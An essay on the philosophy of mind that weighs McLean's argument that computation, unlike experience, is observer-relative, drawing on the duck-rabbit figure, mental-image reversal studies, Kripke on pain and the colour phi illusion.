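# Whether Consciousness Is an Objective Property of the World, and What Follows for Computational Theories of It

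## The argument and the distinctions it depends on

Phenomenal consciousness is the philosophers' name for experience, such as tasting beer, hearing Beethoven's Ninth Symphony or feeling a pain. The standard way of identifying it comes from Nagel (1974), who held in *What is it like to be a bat?* that an organism has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like, for the organism itself, to be that organism. Presumably there is something it is like to be a bat but not to be a brick. Searle (2000), who gives the beer and symphony examples in *Consciousness*, adds that consciousness starts when a person wakes from a dreamless sleep and lasts until the person sleeps again, dies or falls into a coma. He also counts dreams as a form of consciousness.

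Any theory of consciousness must explain which physical systems have experiences and which experiences they have. Computational functionalism is the view that having an experience consists in carrying out the right computation, whether the system is made of neurons or something else.

In late 2024 Euan McLean set out a short argument against computational functionalism in *Do simulacra dream of digital sheep?*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. He argued that computation is not an objective property of the world. He leaned towards thinking that consciousness is one, and if so, consciousness cannot be computation. His next essay, *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, restated the argument by saying that computation belongs to our map of a system, while experience is part of the territory. By then his confidence in computational functionalism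 had dropped from about 80% to about 30%.

The argument has two premises. The first is that there is an observer-independent fact about whether a system has an experience and which experience it is. The second is that there is no observer-independent fact about which computation, if any, a physical system performs. McLean assumes materialism throughout, in the sense that some correct theory would let us infer a system's experiences from its physical properties. He doubts that this theory could be computational.

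### What it is to carry out a computation

According to Richard Rorty's *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* (2014), Hilary Putnam first drew the analogy between the states of a computing machine and the states of a mind in 1960. Later that decade he developed it into the hypothesis, set out in *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975), that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. A "machine table" defines such a state by giving the probability of each next state and each output for every combination of a state and a set of sensory inputs. The table does not specify what the machine is made of, and Putnam observed that even a body with a soul, if souls exist, could satisfy one.

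Putnam argued for this partly by arguing against the rival view that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. Defenders of that view have to find one such state that occurs in mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrial capable of pain, but never in a creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam granted that evolution might have produced such a state, but he thought it far more likely that a mammal and an octopus, for example, could both be hungry while in different physical-chemical states.

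A toy machine with three states shows what a table fixes. It counts pulses and rings a bell on every third.

| Current state | A pulse arrives | No pulse arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A | go to B, stay silent | stay in A, silent |
| B | go to C, stay silent | stay in B, silent |
| C | go to A, ring the bell | stay in C, silent |

State B is nothing more than the state that a pulse leads to from A, and from which another pulse leads silently to C. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, makes the same point with a two-state machine that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. He explains that, according to functionalism, a mental state likewise consists entirely of its relations to inputs, outputs and other states.

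So far the machine is only a table, which cannot ring a bell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes abstract computation, which mathematicians study, from concrete computation in things such as laptops and brains. The mathematics does not settle how the two connect. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out.

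A wooden wheel can be built to rest at twelve, four or eight o'clock. Each push on a lever turns it a third of the way round, and a peg strikes a bell as the wheel returns to twelve. To say that this wheel implements the table, someone has to supply a mapping, a rule that assigns physical states of the system to states of the computation. Here twelve o'clock is A, four o'clock is B, eight o'clock is C, and a push is a pulse. The mapping is good if, from any starting position, pushing the wheel and translating the result gives the same state and output as translating the starting position and looking up its successor in the table. The material does not matter, in the sense that a water tank could pass this test too if each pulse added a cupful and the third cupful made the tank drain and tip a hammer onto the bell.

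Block describes how a bucket of water could count as the odd-and-even machine if a mapping had to match only what actually occurred. Suppose someone shouts "one" at the bucket twice. The bucket's configuration at each shout can be paired with a state of the machine, and the heat it gives off or absorbs can be paired with the words "odd" and "even". The bucket then matches the machine's table because someone chose the pairing afterwards to fit. Block's remedy is to require the right counterfactual behaviour, meaning that the system would also have done what the table prescribes if the inputs had been different. The wheel meets this requirement, since it would have stayed put if nobody had pushed it, but nothing in the pairing guarantees that the bucket does.

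Even the wheel can be mapped in more than one way. If we ignore the bell, we can call twelve o'clock B, four o'clock C and eight o'clock A, and every transition still comes out right. But this is the same computation with its labels shifted round, so it is no problem for a functionalist. The premise about computation requires one system to map equally well onto computations that differ in ways that would matter to experience, with only someone's interpretation as a basis for picking one over another.

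### From a difference in properties to two different things

If A and B are the same thing, whatever is true of A is true of B. So if A has even one property that B lacks, they are not the same thing. McLean's argument has this form, with observer-independence as the property.

Suppose that being in pain just is performing a certain computation. Suppose also that two observers apply different mappings to one device, that the device performs this computation under one mapping but not the other, and that neither observer has made a mistake. Then the device is in pain under one mapping and not under the other, and neither observer is wrong. But by the premise about consciousness, the question of whether the device is in pain has one answer, regardless of who is observing it. So being in pain is not performing that computation.

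The functionalist doesn't gain much by saying that an experience depends on a running program rather than that it is one. In the version of this claim that McLean attacks, running the right program is necessary and sufficient for the experience, and the program specifies every aspect of it. So if there is no fact about whether the program is running, there is no fact about whether the experience is occurring.

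This form of argument is valid but easy to misuse, as Putnam shows in *The Nature of Mental States*. Some philosophers had argued that pain cannot be a brain state because a person can know that she is in pain without knowing anything about her brain. Putnam replied that, by the same reasoning, temperature could not be mean molecular kinetic energy, since anyone can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules. The argument shows only that the two concepts differ. Two things can also seem to differ in a property when the difference is only a manner of speaking. Putnam's example is an image in a mirror, which can be "located" three feet behind the glass, though nobody concludes that the image is not reflected light.

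McLean's argument needs observer-independence to be a feature of experience itself. It fails if "objective" only marks a difference in how we know or talk about experience and computation. Being sure of our own experiences but unsure how to interpret a circuit would be that kind of difference, as in the stove example.

The argument can also fail in a less obvious way. Putnam accepted from the start that one physical system can realise many different automata at once, and even remarked that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. This understandably did not worry him, since his hypothesis requires only that an organism that can feel pain have *at least one* true description of the right kind, and having others does no harm. Similarly, it could be unsettled which of ten computations a brain performs, but settled that it performs one of them. If all ten go with the same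 pain, there is still a fact about the pain. To rule this out, the premise about computation must be either that the acceptable readings of one system imply different experiences, or that descriptions of the right kind are so easy to find that having one does not distinguish a system from anything else.

### Subjective, and still a fact

Searle resolves the apparent contradiction in calling experience objective by separating two senses of "objective" and "subjective", one about knowledge and the other about existence. "Bill Clinton weighs 210 pounds" is objective in the first sense because investigators can settle it whatever they feel about him, while "Bill Clinton is a good president" is subjective. Mountains, molecules and tectonic plates are objective in the second sense because they would exist even if no conscious creature did. Pains, tickles and itches are subjective in that sense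 because they exist only when some subject feels them. Searle uses this distinction to rebut the argument that science is objective, consciousness is subjective, and so there can be no science of consciousness. Although a pain exists subjectively, the claim that a patient is in pain at noon can be objective in the first sense, just as a claim about her weight can.

This clears up most of the paradox but leaves an ambiguity. Money, like pain, would vanish along with all conscious creatures, so both could loosely be said to exist "subjectively", but they depend on minds in different ways. A banknote is money because people treat it as money, whereas a headache would go on hurting even if everyone else denied that it hurt. The person with the headache is its subject, but their interpretation does not make it what it is. The premise about consciousness therefore allows consciousness to depend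 on a subject but not on an interpreter. Searle puts computation in the same category as money. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle 1990) holds that computation is observer-relative, as being a chair is, unlike mass or photosynthesis.

Nagel reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argues that facts about experience embody a point of view, and that a human cannot learn what sonar is like for a bat from any amount of bat neurophysiology. But the point of view he means is a type, not something private to one individual. People can often take up each other's point of view, so one person can know and say what another's experience is like. In that sense, he writes, phenomenological facts are "perfectly objective". These facts hold even when nobody can take up the point of view. Intelligent Martians who failed to imagine human experience would be wrong to conclude that there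 is nothing precise it is like to be human, and we know they would be wrong because we know what it is like.

Nagel's argument shows less than readers often think. In a later comment he rejected the suggestion that we can know nothing of what it is like to be a bat, and said that findings about bats' experience were just the kind he had hoped for. Nor did he conclude in 1974 that materialism is false, only that nobody yet understands how it could be true. He also uses "objective" in a further sense, in which a description is more objective the less it relies on any particular viewpoint. Lightning has an objective character in this sense, which a sightless Martian could study, but experience seems to have none. The premise about consciousness can therefore draw on Nagel's realism, but it should not be read with this sense of "objective".

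### Five claims inside one word

McLean writes that consciousness is a natural kind, that there is an objective fact of the matter about it, that it does not depend on an observer, and that it is intrinsic. People also tend to assume that such a thing must have a sharp boundary, so "objective" ends up covering five separate claims. Everyday examples show that some of these claims can be true without the others.

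A car may be doing 50 kilometres an hour relative to the road and zero relative to the lorry beside it. Both figures are facts, and neither depends on anyone's opinion. But neither velocity is intrinsic, because an intrinsic property is one that a thing has because of how it is in itself, not because of its relations to other things. Whether a note is genuine currency is also a fact, but it depends on what people and their institutions accept. How much hair a man has on his head doesn't depend on anyone's attitude, or on much outside the head. But baldness is vague, since no exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, and for some men there may be no fact about whether they are bald.

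An atom is gold if it has 79 protons, a definite and intrinsic property that doesn't depend on anyone's decision. Gold is also a natural kind, a grouping that reflects how the world is organised and not merely how we sort it, so its proton number helps explain its colour and resistance to rust. A definite boundary isn't enough to make a class a natural kind. The things now moving at exactly 50 kilometres an hour relative to the road form a definite class, but no scientist would study them as a group.

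At minimum, the argument needs two of the five claims, that there is a fact about experience and that this fact does not depend on observers. It does not need the claim that consciousness is a natural kind. Whether it needs the others depends on what the case against computation establishes, because the argument must deny computation the same property it affirms of experience. Searle writes both that syntax, the pattern of symbols in a program, is not intrinsic to physics and that it is relative to an observer. These are different claims, since velocity is relational but does not depend on an observer in this sense. If computation were merely relational, as velocity is, the argument would work only with the stronger premise that experience is intrinsic. Similarly, when McLean calls computation "fuzzy" in his restatement, he may mean that it depends on interpretation. If he meant only that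 it has borderline cases, he would need experience to have none, which is much harder to believe than that there is a fact about whether someone is in pain.

None of the five is a claim about what anyone can find out. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs when he died, though nobody will ever know it. Nagel's example is that there would have been transfinite numbers even if the Black Death had wiped out humanity before Cantor discovered them. This caution applies to both premises. There might be a fact about whether a bat enjoys flying even if no scientist could ever tell. There might also be a fact about which program an unfamiliar machine is running even if no engineer could work it out, so the engineer's failure would not support the premise about computation. Searle, at least, does not argue from such a failure. When he writes that nobody could discover that something is intrinsically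 a digital computer, he means that there is no such fact to discover, because computational states are assigned to the physics from outside.

### Three ways for a computational theory to respond

One response is to accept the conclusion and look elsewhere for what experience is. Searle regards it as a biological phenomenon in exactly the same sense as digestion and photosynthesis. More recently, Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, challenges the assumption that computation is the right basis and turns to biology. Theorists who accept the conclusion give up the claim that the program by itself is enough, but they can still accept that conscious AI is possible. McLean does, since whatever produces experience might be present in a machine or accompany certain computations.

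A computational theorist can also deny the premise about computation. David Chalmers does so in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which holds that a system implements a computation if its causal structure (which parts affect which others, and how) mirrors the computation's formal structure. Causal structure does not depend on an observer. If this condition is strict enough that each system implements only one computation, or several that all go with the same experience, the argument loses that premise. The theorist must still show that the condition is strict enough without making experience depend on things that seem irrelevant to it.

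The remaining option is to deny the premise about consciousness. Illusionists do this most directly. They hold that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not, and that what needs explaining is why it seems to. Others still use the word but hold that whether a system is conscious depends partly on how we classify or describe it. Commenting on McLean's *Is the mind a program?* (2024), Rafael Harth pointed out that "functionalist" names two groups with incompatible beliefs. The realists think that consciousness is a well-defined thing and that the computation determines how it arises. The rest think consciousness is only an intuitive model, and Harth suggests that functionalism is close to trivial for them. McLean's argument is aimed at the realists. Someone who treats consciousness as an intuitive model can accept everything he says about computation and still have no reason to give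 up functionalism.

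## The duck-rabbit drawing: what is open to interpretation and what is not

McLean illustrates the premise about consciousness with a line drawing that looks like a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right. He writes that what the drawing represents is up to interpretation, but whether you are having an experience of looking at it is not up to interpretation in the same way. He grants that people can misinterpret their experiences, as dreamers do, but his claim is about the raw experience, which he thinks is there before anyone analyses it.

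An anonymous artist drew the duck-rabbit as a joke for the 23 October 1892 issue of *Fliegende Blätter*, a German humour magazine. Pictures from History's *Germany* describes this as apparently the first published version. The caption was a riddle about which animals are most like each other, with the answer "Rabbit and Duck". *Harper's Weekly* printed a version within a month, and according to MathWorld's *Rabbit-Duck Illusion*, the American psychologist Joseph Jastrow based his 1899 drawing on that one. Jastrow used his drawing alongside the Necker cube, a wire-frame cube that seems to face first one way and then another, to argue that perception depends on mental activity as well as on the stimulus.

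Ludwig Wittgenstein made the drawing famous among philosophers in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he discusses what he calls "noticing an aspect". Artefacts of Writing's *Wittgenstein's duck-rabbit.2* (2021) connects the passage to a remark about a cube in his much earlier *Tractatus*. Wittgenstein distinguishes two uses of the word "see". You can say what you see by describing or copying what is in front of you. You can also say that you see a likeness between two faces, which another person might miss while seeing both faces just as clearly. He thought the distinction mattered because of "the difference of category between the two 'objects' of sight". A viewer who copied the duck-rabbit before and after it flipped would produce two matching copies, yet she would say that she now sees something different. He also noticed that a person who has only ever seen the rabbit would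 say that the drawing is a picture of a rabbit, not that she sees it *as* a rabbit.

### Four questions about one drawing

Suppose Anna and Ben are looking at the drawing at noon, and she sees a duck while he sees a rabbit. We might ask four questions: what marks are on the page, what they depict, what each viewer sees them as, and whether either is having a visual experience at all.

The ink curves have the same lengths and angles for Anna as for Ben, and either of them could settle a dispute about this by measuring the drawing.

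McLean says that what the marks depict is open to interpretation. An obvious objection is that the artist's intention settles what they depict, whatever viewers see in them. A portrait of one twin may look just as much like the other, but it depicts the twin the painter meant to paint. If this is right, the 1892 drawing depicts both a duck and a rabbit, since the caption makes clear that the artist meant both.

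In other cases, the maker meant only one thing. Kihlstrom, Peterson and colleagues (2018), in *Orientation and Experience in the Perception of Form*, describe a mobile of whales, bought at an aquarium, in which one whale's silhouette could also look like a kangaroo hopping the other way. They made a drawing from it, adjusting the outline slightly to help the kangaroo, and showed it to 2,043 American and Australian students. All but four saw a whale or a similar sea animal, while 43.7% saw a kangaroo or a similar land animal. The mobile's designer meant a whale, so if intention fixes depiction, anyone who takes the mobile to depict a kangaroo is wrong about what it depicts, though not about what they see in it.

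I think this objection succeeds against the idea that each viewer decides what a picture depicts, but it doesn't make depiction a fact about the ink alone. If the tide happened to scratch the same curve into wet sand, no one would have intended it to depict anything, and nothing about the sand would make it a picture of a duck or of a rabbit. McLean's contrast therefore needs only a small correction. Depiction is still observer-relative in the sense that matters here, as long as we count the artist among the people whose use or interpretation it depends on.

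What Anna sees the drawing *as* depends on interpretation in one sense but not in another. For Anna to see a duck, her visual system has to treat the two long shapes as a bill and not as ears, and one end of the head as the front. Kihlstrom and colleagues point out that both assignments change when the figure flips. Past experience seems to matter too, since 54% of the Australian students saw the kangaroo, compared with 31% of the Americans. So interpretation by Anna's own mind helps cause what she sees. But it doesn't follow that what she sees depends on how anyone interprets *her*. Ben can't make Anna see a rabbit just by describing her as seeing one. Only this second kind of dependence would conflict with the premise about consciousness.

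A demonstration by two psychologists, Jensen and Mathewson, illustrates that the difference between duck and rabbit lies in the viewer. According to the Beckman Institute (2011), someone drew two duck-rabbit figures on a board at a lab meeting, and Jensen said that she could see one as a duck and the other as a rabbit. None of her colleagues could do this until she told them to picture one eating the other, and then, Mathewson recalled, they all could. If the two figures have the same shape, their shape can't explain why one looks like a duck and the other like a rabbit. On McLean's materialist assumption, the viewer's brain must handle the two figures differently. Similarly, something in Anna's brain must change when her single drawing switches between duck and rabbit, since nothing on the page changes.

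Whether Anna is having any visual experience has the same answer before and after the flip, and the answer would be the same if she had never heard of ducks and saw only a tangle of lines. McLean also holds that she cannot be wrong about whether she is having one, but the argument from the drawing does not depend on that claim.

### Reversing a mental image

Mental images provide a test of something close to McLean's contrast, because they are experiences but also seem to resemble pictures. Someone who has seen only the duck can close her eyes and imagine the drawing. If her image is like a drawing, she should be able to inspect it and find the rabbit.

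Chambers and Reisberg tried this in 1985, and *Neither Pictures Nor Propositions* (Reisberg and Chambers, 1986) describes the experiment. They first trained people on other ambiguous figures, so that everyone understood what it means for a figure to reverse. Then they showed the duck-rabbit for only five seconds, which pilot work suggested was long enough to memorise it but too short to find both animals. They asked each person to form a "mental picture" that they could draw later. After practising on another figure, which looks like either a chef or a dog, each person recalled the image of the duck-rabbit and tried to find the other animal in it, with hints about where to look. None of the 15 people succeeded. Each of them then drew the image, and all 15 found the other animal in their drawing.

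The drawings serve as a control because they show that people had remembered enough of the shape to see either animal in it. Reisberg and Chambers also showed the drawings to new viewers, who found both interpretations. Further groups of ten people tried the duck-rabbit, the Necker cube and an ambiguous staircase, and again nobody reversed a mental image. All ten people in each group reversed their own drawings, except in one group, where six did.

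Reisberg and Chambers conclude that a mental image, unlike a picture, is never without an interpretation. They compare it to a thought about tigers. It would be absurd for someone to say that she believes she is thinking about tigers but might be mistaken, because the thought is about whatever she understands it to be about. Likewise, a mental image is an image *of* a duck from the moment it appears. This seems to support McLean, since the content of the experience is apparently not open to interpretation.

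Later experiments contradicted the strong form of the result. Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989), in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, found that people could discover new interpretations of their images under suitable conditions. For example, some people who imagined a capital D lying on its side on top of a J recognised an umbrella. Peterson, Kihlstrom and colleagues (1992), in *Mental images can be ambiguous*, ran four experiments with the duck-rabbit and other classic figures. People often gave new meanings to the parts of an image. They could also swap its front and back, particularly after a hint such as an explicit suggestion or a better-chosen practice figure. When Hyman and Neisser told people to treat the back of the head they had seen as the front of a different animal's head, 11 out of 20 reversed the image.

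Naming the drawing may be part of why people find it hard to reverse from memory. *Mental image reversal and verbal recoding* (Brandimonte and Gerbino, 1993) reports that some people repeated "la-la" while they looked at the drawing, to stop them from silently naming it. They were later better at reversing their mental images than people who had not done this. Someone who names the drawing "duck" presumably remembers less of its shape, or rebuilds the image from the name.

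Slezak (1992), in *When Can Visual Images Be Re-Interpreted*, was not persuaded that such successes show that mental images are like pictures. He worried that people who expect an ambiguous figure may notice both readings while still looking at it. This worry is reasonable, since 6 of 25 adults in Brandimonte and Gerbino's own pilot study found the second animal within three seconds. Slezak used new figures, such as a duckling that becomes a rabbit after a quarter turn, and did not reveal the task until people had memorised all of them. They then found the alternative in only 8 of 100 attempts. When he gave people three minutes to study a single figure, they succeeded in 2 of 23 attempts. Some insisted that their rotated image was a duckling on its back. He argued that if people need special hints to reverse an image but reverse a drawing spontaneously, that is a difference between the two.

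Mental images are hard to reverse, but not impossible. Reisberg and Chambers can still say that a person who succeeds has replaced a duck image with a rabbit image of the same shape, rather than reinterpreted a single image. They admit that this appears to make their view impossible to refute, and respond by showing that the way a person understands an image limits what she can discover in it. They had 15 people memorise an outline of Texas turned on its side. When asked to rotate the image upright, none of them recognised Texas, even with the clue that the shape resembled a familiar geographical form. Another 15 were asked to think of the left edge as the top, and 7 recognised it. Both groups imagined the same shape, but only the second was told to change which side counted as the top. Reisberg and Chambers explain the result by saying that how a shape looks depends on which way up we take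 it to be, which is also why a square standing on its corner looks like a diamond.

None of this counts against the claim that there is a fact about what someone is imagining. The two camps disagree about how a person gets from a duck image to a rabbit image, but both assume that she has one or the other at a given moment. The Texas result does, however, call the word "raw" into question.

Studies of viewers also suggest that a drawing can be ambiguous without anyone experiencing it as ambiguous. Rock and Mitchener reported in 1992 that viewers must know that a figure is ambiguous in order to see it reverse. *Seeing reversals in ambiguous images* (2014) describes an attempt to replicate this with 190 people, randomly assigned to an informed or an uninformed group, who each saw six ambiguous and six unambiguous images. The informed group was significantly more likely to see reversals, but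 contrary to Rock and Mitchener's claim, the knowledge was not strictly necessary. *Children’s understanding of ambiguous figures* concludes that children try to reverse a figure only once they can grasp that it can represent two things. Someone who lacks this knowledge can have an unambiguous experience of a duck while looking at a drawing that can also be seen as a rabbit.

### Testing the analogy

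McLean uses the duck-rabbit drawing to show that what a picture depicts depends on someone's interpretation, while the act of looking at it does not. Having a visual experience is therefore different from depicting something, but no functionalist denies this. The drawing would count against computational functionalism only if it showed something more about experience or computation.

According to the premise, there is a fact about whether a system has an experience and a fact about which experience it has. The drawing supports the first claim more convincingly than the second. To say which experience Anna is having, we have to decide whether the duck is part of it. If it is, her experience already contains an interpretation and is not raw in McLean's sense, although there may still be a fact about it. If the duck is only a judgement she adds to an experience of lines and colours, then the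 raw experience is the same before and after the flip, and the premise does not cover much of what people ordinarily call their experience. The Texas result seems to me to favour the first option, since changing how people understood a shape apparently changed what it looked like to them.

It isn't always clear whether someone has seen a figure differently or only labelled it differently. Some of the students in Kihlstrom and colleagues' pilot study listed both "whale" and "dolphin". The researchers could not tell whether these students had seen the figure in two ways or had given it two names, so they counted the answers as equivalent. There may have been a fact in each case that the researchers could not discover, but the drawing gives us no reason to be sure of this. Wittgenstein is awkward to cite in support here, because he would probably have been suspicious of the question of which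 properties the raw experience has. He thought it misleading to model a visual impression on an inner picture, and warned that if we treat the impression's organisation as a property on a par with its colours and shapes, we end up with a strange, shifting inner object that doesn't exist.

The analogy is even weaker when applied to computation. The wooden wheel rings its bell on every third push whether or not anyone thinks of it as a counter, and a mapping has to respect such facts about its behaviour. The drawing has no behaviour that an interpretation must respect in this way. A functionalist can therefore agree that depiction is up to interpretation but deny that computation is.

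The comparison works better for what a computation is *about*. The wheel's three positions could stand for the beats of a waltz or the shifts in a factory, and nothing in the wood determines which. But the functionalist's theory, at least in Putnam's version, is about the transitions between states, and these are the same under either interpretation. McLean needs the computation itself to be ambiguous. Some devices do seem to compute two different functions at once, and they are much better evidence for the premise about computation than a drawing could be.

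A functionalist can even use the duck-rabbit. When Anna switches from seeing a duck to seeing a rabbit, the ink stays the same, but she becomes ready to say "rabbit" and to look for a mouth on the right-hand side, as we would expect if seeing a rabbit were a functional state. This functionalist agrees with McLean that there is a fact about what Anna sees, and says that the fact consists in which computation her brain is performing. McLean's example can't show that this is wrong, because that would take two interpretations of Anna, and the example only has two interpretations of the drawing.

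## Two detectors that disagree: whether the subject's own view settles what is experienced

McLean has another example that does involve two interpretations of a person. Two philosophers, René and Daniel, have each built an experience detector and ask to try it on you. René puts electrodes on your head, and his laptop prints a description of what you are experiencing. Daniel does the same with a portable brain scanner and his own software. Both men are computational functionalists, so both programs interpret the readings as signs of a computation your brain is performing. But the programs use different mappings from brain states to computational states, and the printouts describe different experiences.

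McLean argues that when the two detectors disagree, at least one of them must be wrong from your point of view, because there is one correct answer, the experience you are having. If you are looking at a tomato, and René's printout reads "something round and red" while Daniel's reads "a smell of burnt toast", you can reject Daniel's without knowing anything about his software.

A disagreement between two instruments usually reveals little about the nature of what they measure. If one thermometer in a room reads 18 degrees and another reads 23, at least one is faulty, but this isn't evidence against the theory that heat is the motion of molecules. A functionalist can likewise say that Daniel chose a bad mapping. The example threatens functionalism only if both mappings are equally good by every standard a functionalist can offer. The claim that they are equally good is the premise about computation,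 and it needs its own argument. McLean uses René and Daniel to support the premise about consciousness. He thinks your experience is a fact that neither man's mapping can change, and that you know it in a way neither of them does.

He considers the objection that you might be mistaken about your own experience. He replies that phenomenal consciousness is, by definition, something you can't be confused about, and that it has no distinction between appearance and reality. If you feel confused, the confusion is part of the experience.

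### Why pain is not like heat

Kripke (1980) gives the best-known defence of this principle in *Naming and Necessity*. He was arguing against philosophers who held that pain is the stimulation of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre) in the same way that heat is the motion of molecules. He pointed out that a sensation comes between the molecules and the observer, so someone can have the sensation of heat when there is no heat, or lack it when there is. But in the case of pain, Kripke wrote, "there is no 'appearance' beyond the mental phenomenon itself", so anyone who has exactly the evidence she would have if she were in pain is in pain.

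Searle argues for the same principle from the way science corrects appearances. The sun seems to sink below the horizon, but the earth is turning, so we can call the sunset an illusion. We can't call consciousness an illusion in the same way, because an illusion of being conscious would itself be a conscious experience.

Kripke also imagines God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving. To make that motion *feel* hot, God must also create creatures with the right sensations. But once a pain exists, God has nothing more to do to make it a pain. This seems to me the most useful part of Kripke's discussion for McLean, because if a brain process counted as pain only under someone's interpretation, that interpretation would be the extra step that pain doesn't need.

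Kripke thought these considerations counted heavily against the usual forms of materialism, which McLean assumes. McLean doesn't have to agree, because the case against materialism also depends on the claim that C-fibres really could fire without any pain, and someone can accept the principle about appearance while denying that claim.

The principle is also weaker than it sounds, because it is about a person's evidence, not her judgements. Suppose a nervous patient yells "That hurts!" when the dentist's mirror touches her gum, and a second later admits that it was only cold. The principle implies that she was in pain if everything was for her just as it is when she is in pain, but it doesn't imply that this condition was met or that her yell was accurate.

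### The steps from one's own case to every system

McLean's conclusion is much stronger than the thought that I can't be wrong about having an experience. The route from one to the other seems to be this:

1. If it seems to me that I am having an experience, then I am having one.
2. What my experience is like is just how things seem to me.
3. So there is a fact about which experience I am having, and nobody's interpretation of my brain can change it.
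4. This fact is exact, in the sense that every question about what my experience is like has an answer.
5. The same is true of any system that might have experiences.

The first three steps are plausible, at least to someone who is not already an illusionist, but step 4 does not follow from them. Philosophers have long used the example of a speckled hen glimpsed for a moment. The hen seems to you to have a lot of speckles, but it does not seem to you to have 48 or to have 49. If René's printout gives 48 and Daniel's gives 49, the principle that experience is just how things seem gives us no reason to think either is right. It even gives us a reason to think neither is, because if things seem indefinite to you, then your experience is indefinite.

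McLean often doesn't need step 4. When one printout reads "tomato" and the other "burnt toast", a rough fact about your experience is enough to rule one of them out. He needs an exact fact only if the rival mappings that functionalists can't exclude imply nearly identical experiences.

Step 5 is harder to drop, because McLean wants to apply the argument to computers. You can appeal to how things seem to you, but nobody can appeal to how things seem to a simulated brain without first assuming that it has a point of view. In *Blocking Kripke's Argument Against the Type-Identity Theory of Mind*, Gozzano (2022) raises a related difficulty about other people, arguing that we cannot establish the conditions under which two subjects have the same experience. If so, my certainty about my own experience doesn't give me a standard for comparing it with yours, let alone a machine's.

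The best defense of step 5 is probably that experience is the same kind of thing wherever it occurs. By analogy, if whether this ring is gold doesn't depend on an observer, then whether a distant asteroid contains gold doesn't either. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the claim that consciousness is a natural kind. McLean includes that claim in his statement of the premise about consciousness, but the subject's own view does not establish it.

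### A red spot that turns green

Your own view may be unable to settle some questions about your experience. The standard example is an illusion called colour phi. If a small light flashes and another flashes nearby a moment later, people see one spot moving between them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the two lights had different colours.

Kolers and von Grünau (1976), in *Shape and Color in Apparent Motion*, tested flashes of different colours. People saw a red spot start to move and then turn green abruptly in the middle of its path. The spot did not pass through orange and yellow or fade to a neutral colour first, although one shape seems to change smoothly into the other when the flashes differ in shape. People reported the abrupt change on the first trial, and they used a pointer to mark where it had happened. According to *The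 Logic of Appearance*, each flash lasted about 150 milliseconds, with a gap of about 50 milliseconds, so the green light came on about 200 milliseconds after the red one.

People report that the spot turned green *before* it reached the second location. But until the green light came on, their brains had no information that green was coming or where it would appear, so the brain must have worked out the motion and the colour change after the second flash. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne discuss two accounts of how this could happen in *Time and the Observer* (1992).

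On the revised-memory account, you first experience a stationary red spot and then a stationary green one. A fraction of a second later, your brain replaces that memory with one of a moving spot that changed colour, so you report an experience you never had. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this "Orwellian", after the Ministry of Truth in *1984*, which rewrites old records.

On the delayed-experience account, your brain holds back the red spot until the green one has arrived, adds the motion and the colour change, and only then produces an experience. You remember that experience correctly. This account is called "Stalinesque", after Stalin's show trials, which took place but followed a script.

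We might try to decide between these accounts by asking people to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that people would press just as quickly whether or not a green spot followed. They argue that such deliberate responses are already almost as fast as nerves and muscles allow, which leaves no room for a 200-millisecond wait. This result would seem to favor the revised-memory account, but a defender of delayed experience can say that the red spot triggered the button press unconsciously, before the person experienced anything.

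The person who saw the spot can't decide the matter either. She remembers a red spot that moved and turned green, as she would on both accounts. Dennett and Kinsbourne think the accounts also agree about which processes happen in the brain and when, and disagree only about whether a certain process comes before or after the moment of consciousness. They conclude that the difference is merely verbal, because there is no such moment. On their view, the brain has no place where everything comes together for an observer to see, and so no point that a content has to reach to become conscious.

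On their own theory, the brain only needs to conclude that the spot moved, not produce the missing part of its journey. They compare this to a British commander in Calcutta who hears about the Battle of New Orleans before he hears about the peace treaty signed two weeks earlier. He can conclude from the dates on the letters that the treaty came first, without receiving the letters again in the right order.

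Suppose René and Daniel point their detectors at someone watching the two lights. At 180 milliseconds, just before the green light comes on, Daniel's machine prints "a stationary red spot" and René's prints "nothing yet". A second later both machines print "a red spot that moved and turned green", and the subject says that this is what she saw. Her report fits both records, so she can't say which machine was right about the earlier moment.

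### What the illusion does to the premise

Dennett and Kinsbourne claim that nothing could settle the question, and conclude that there is no fact about it. A realist can reject this inference, since there can be facts that nobody will ever discover, such as how many hairs Caesar had.

This reply raises a bigger problem for McLean than for other realists, because he believes there is a fact about your experience on the grounds that your experience is simply how things seem to you. If there is a fact about your experience that you can't discover from your own point of view, then your point of view doesn't settle what you experience, and McLean needs another reason to believe in that fact.

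He could answer that the principle is about how things seem *at the time*. At 180 milliseconds, things either seemed to the subject to include a red spot or they didn't, and her later report relies on memory, which can be wrong. I think this is the right answer for a realist, but it requires seemings that exist apart from any judgement the subject makes about them, because she cannot form such a judgement within those few milliseconds. Dennett and Kinsbourne would deny that there are any such seemings, and colour phi cannot show that they are right. It does show that the subject's own report is no longer authoritative at short timescales.

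Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument counts against the exactness in step 4, but not against there being any fact about what someone experiences. They agree that the subject was conscious of a red spot that moved and turned green, and they would presumably agree that Daniel's printout about burnt toast was wrong.

### Later experiments

Colour phi is one of many effects in which a later stimulus changes how people perceive an earlier one. In another, the "cutaneous rabbit", a device taps someone's arm five times at the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm, with 50 to 200 milliseconds between taps. People feel the taps hop up the arm at equal distances, starting from the second tap. If the device stops after the wrist, they feel all five taps there. So the taps near the elbow affect where people feel the earlier taps.

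The time limits vary with the effect. *Postdiction*, a review of such effects, puts the window at around 100 to 200 milliseconds. A version of the rabbit illusion with flashes of light seems to work over longer intervals. *Individual alpha frequency tACS modifies the detection of space–time optical illusion* reports an experiment in which 33 people still experienced the illusion with 250 or even 500 milliseconds between flashes. At the longer intervals, the illusion may involve attention as well as perception.

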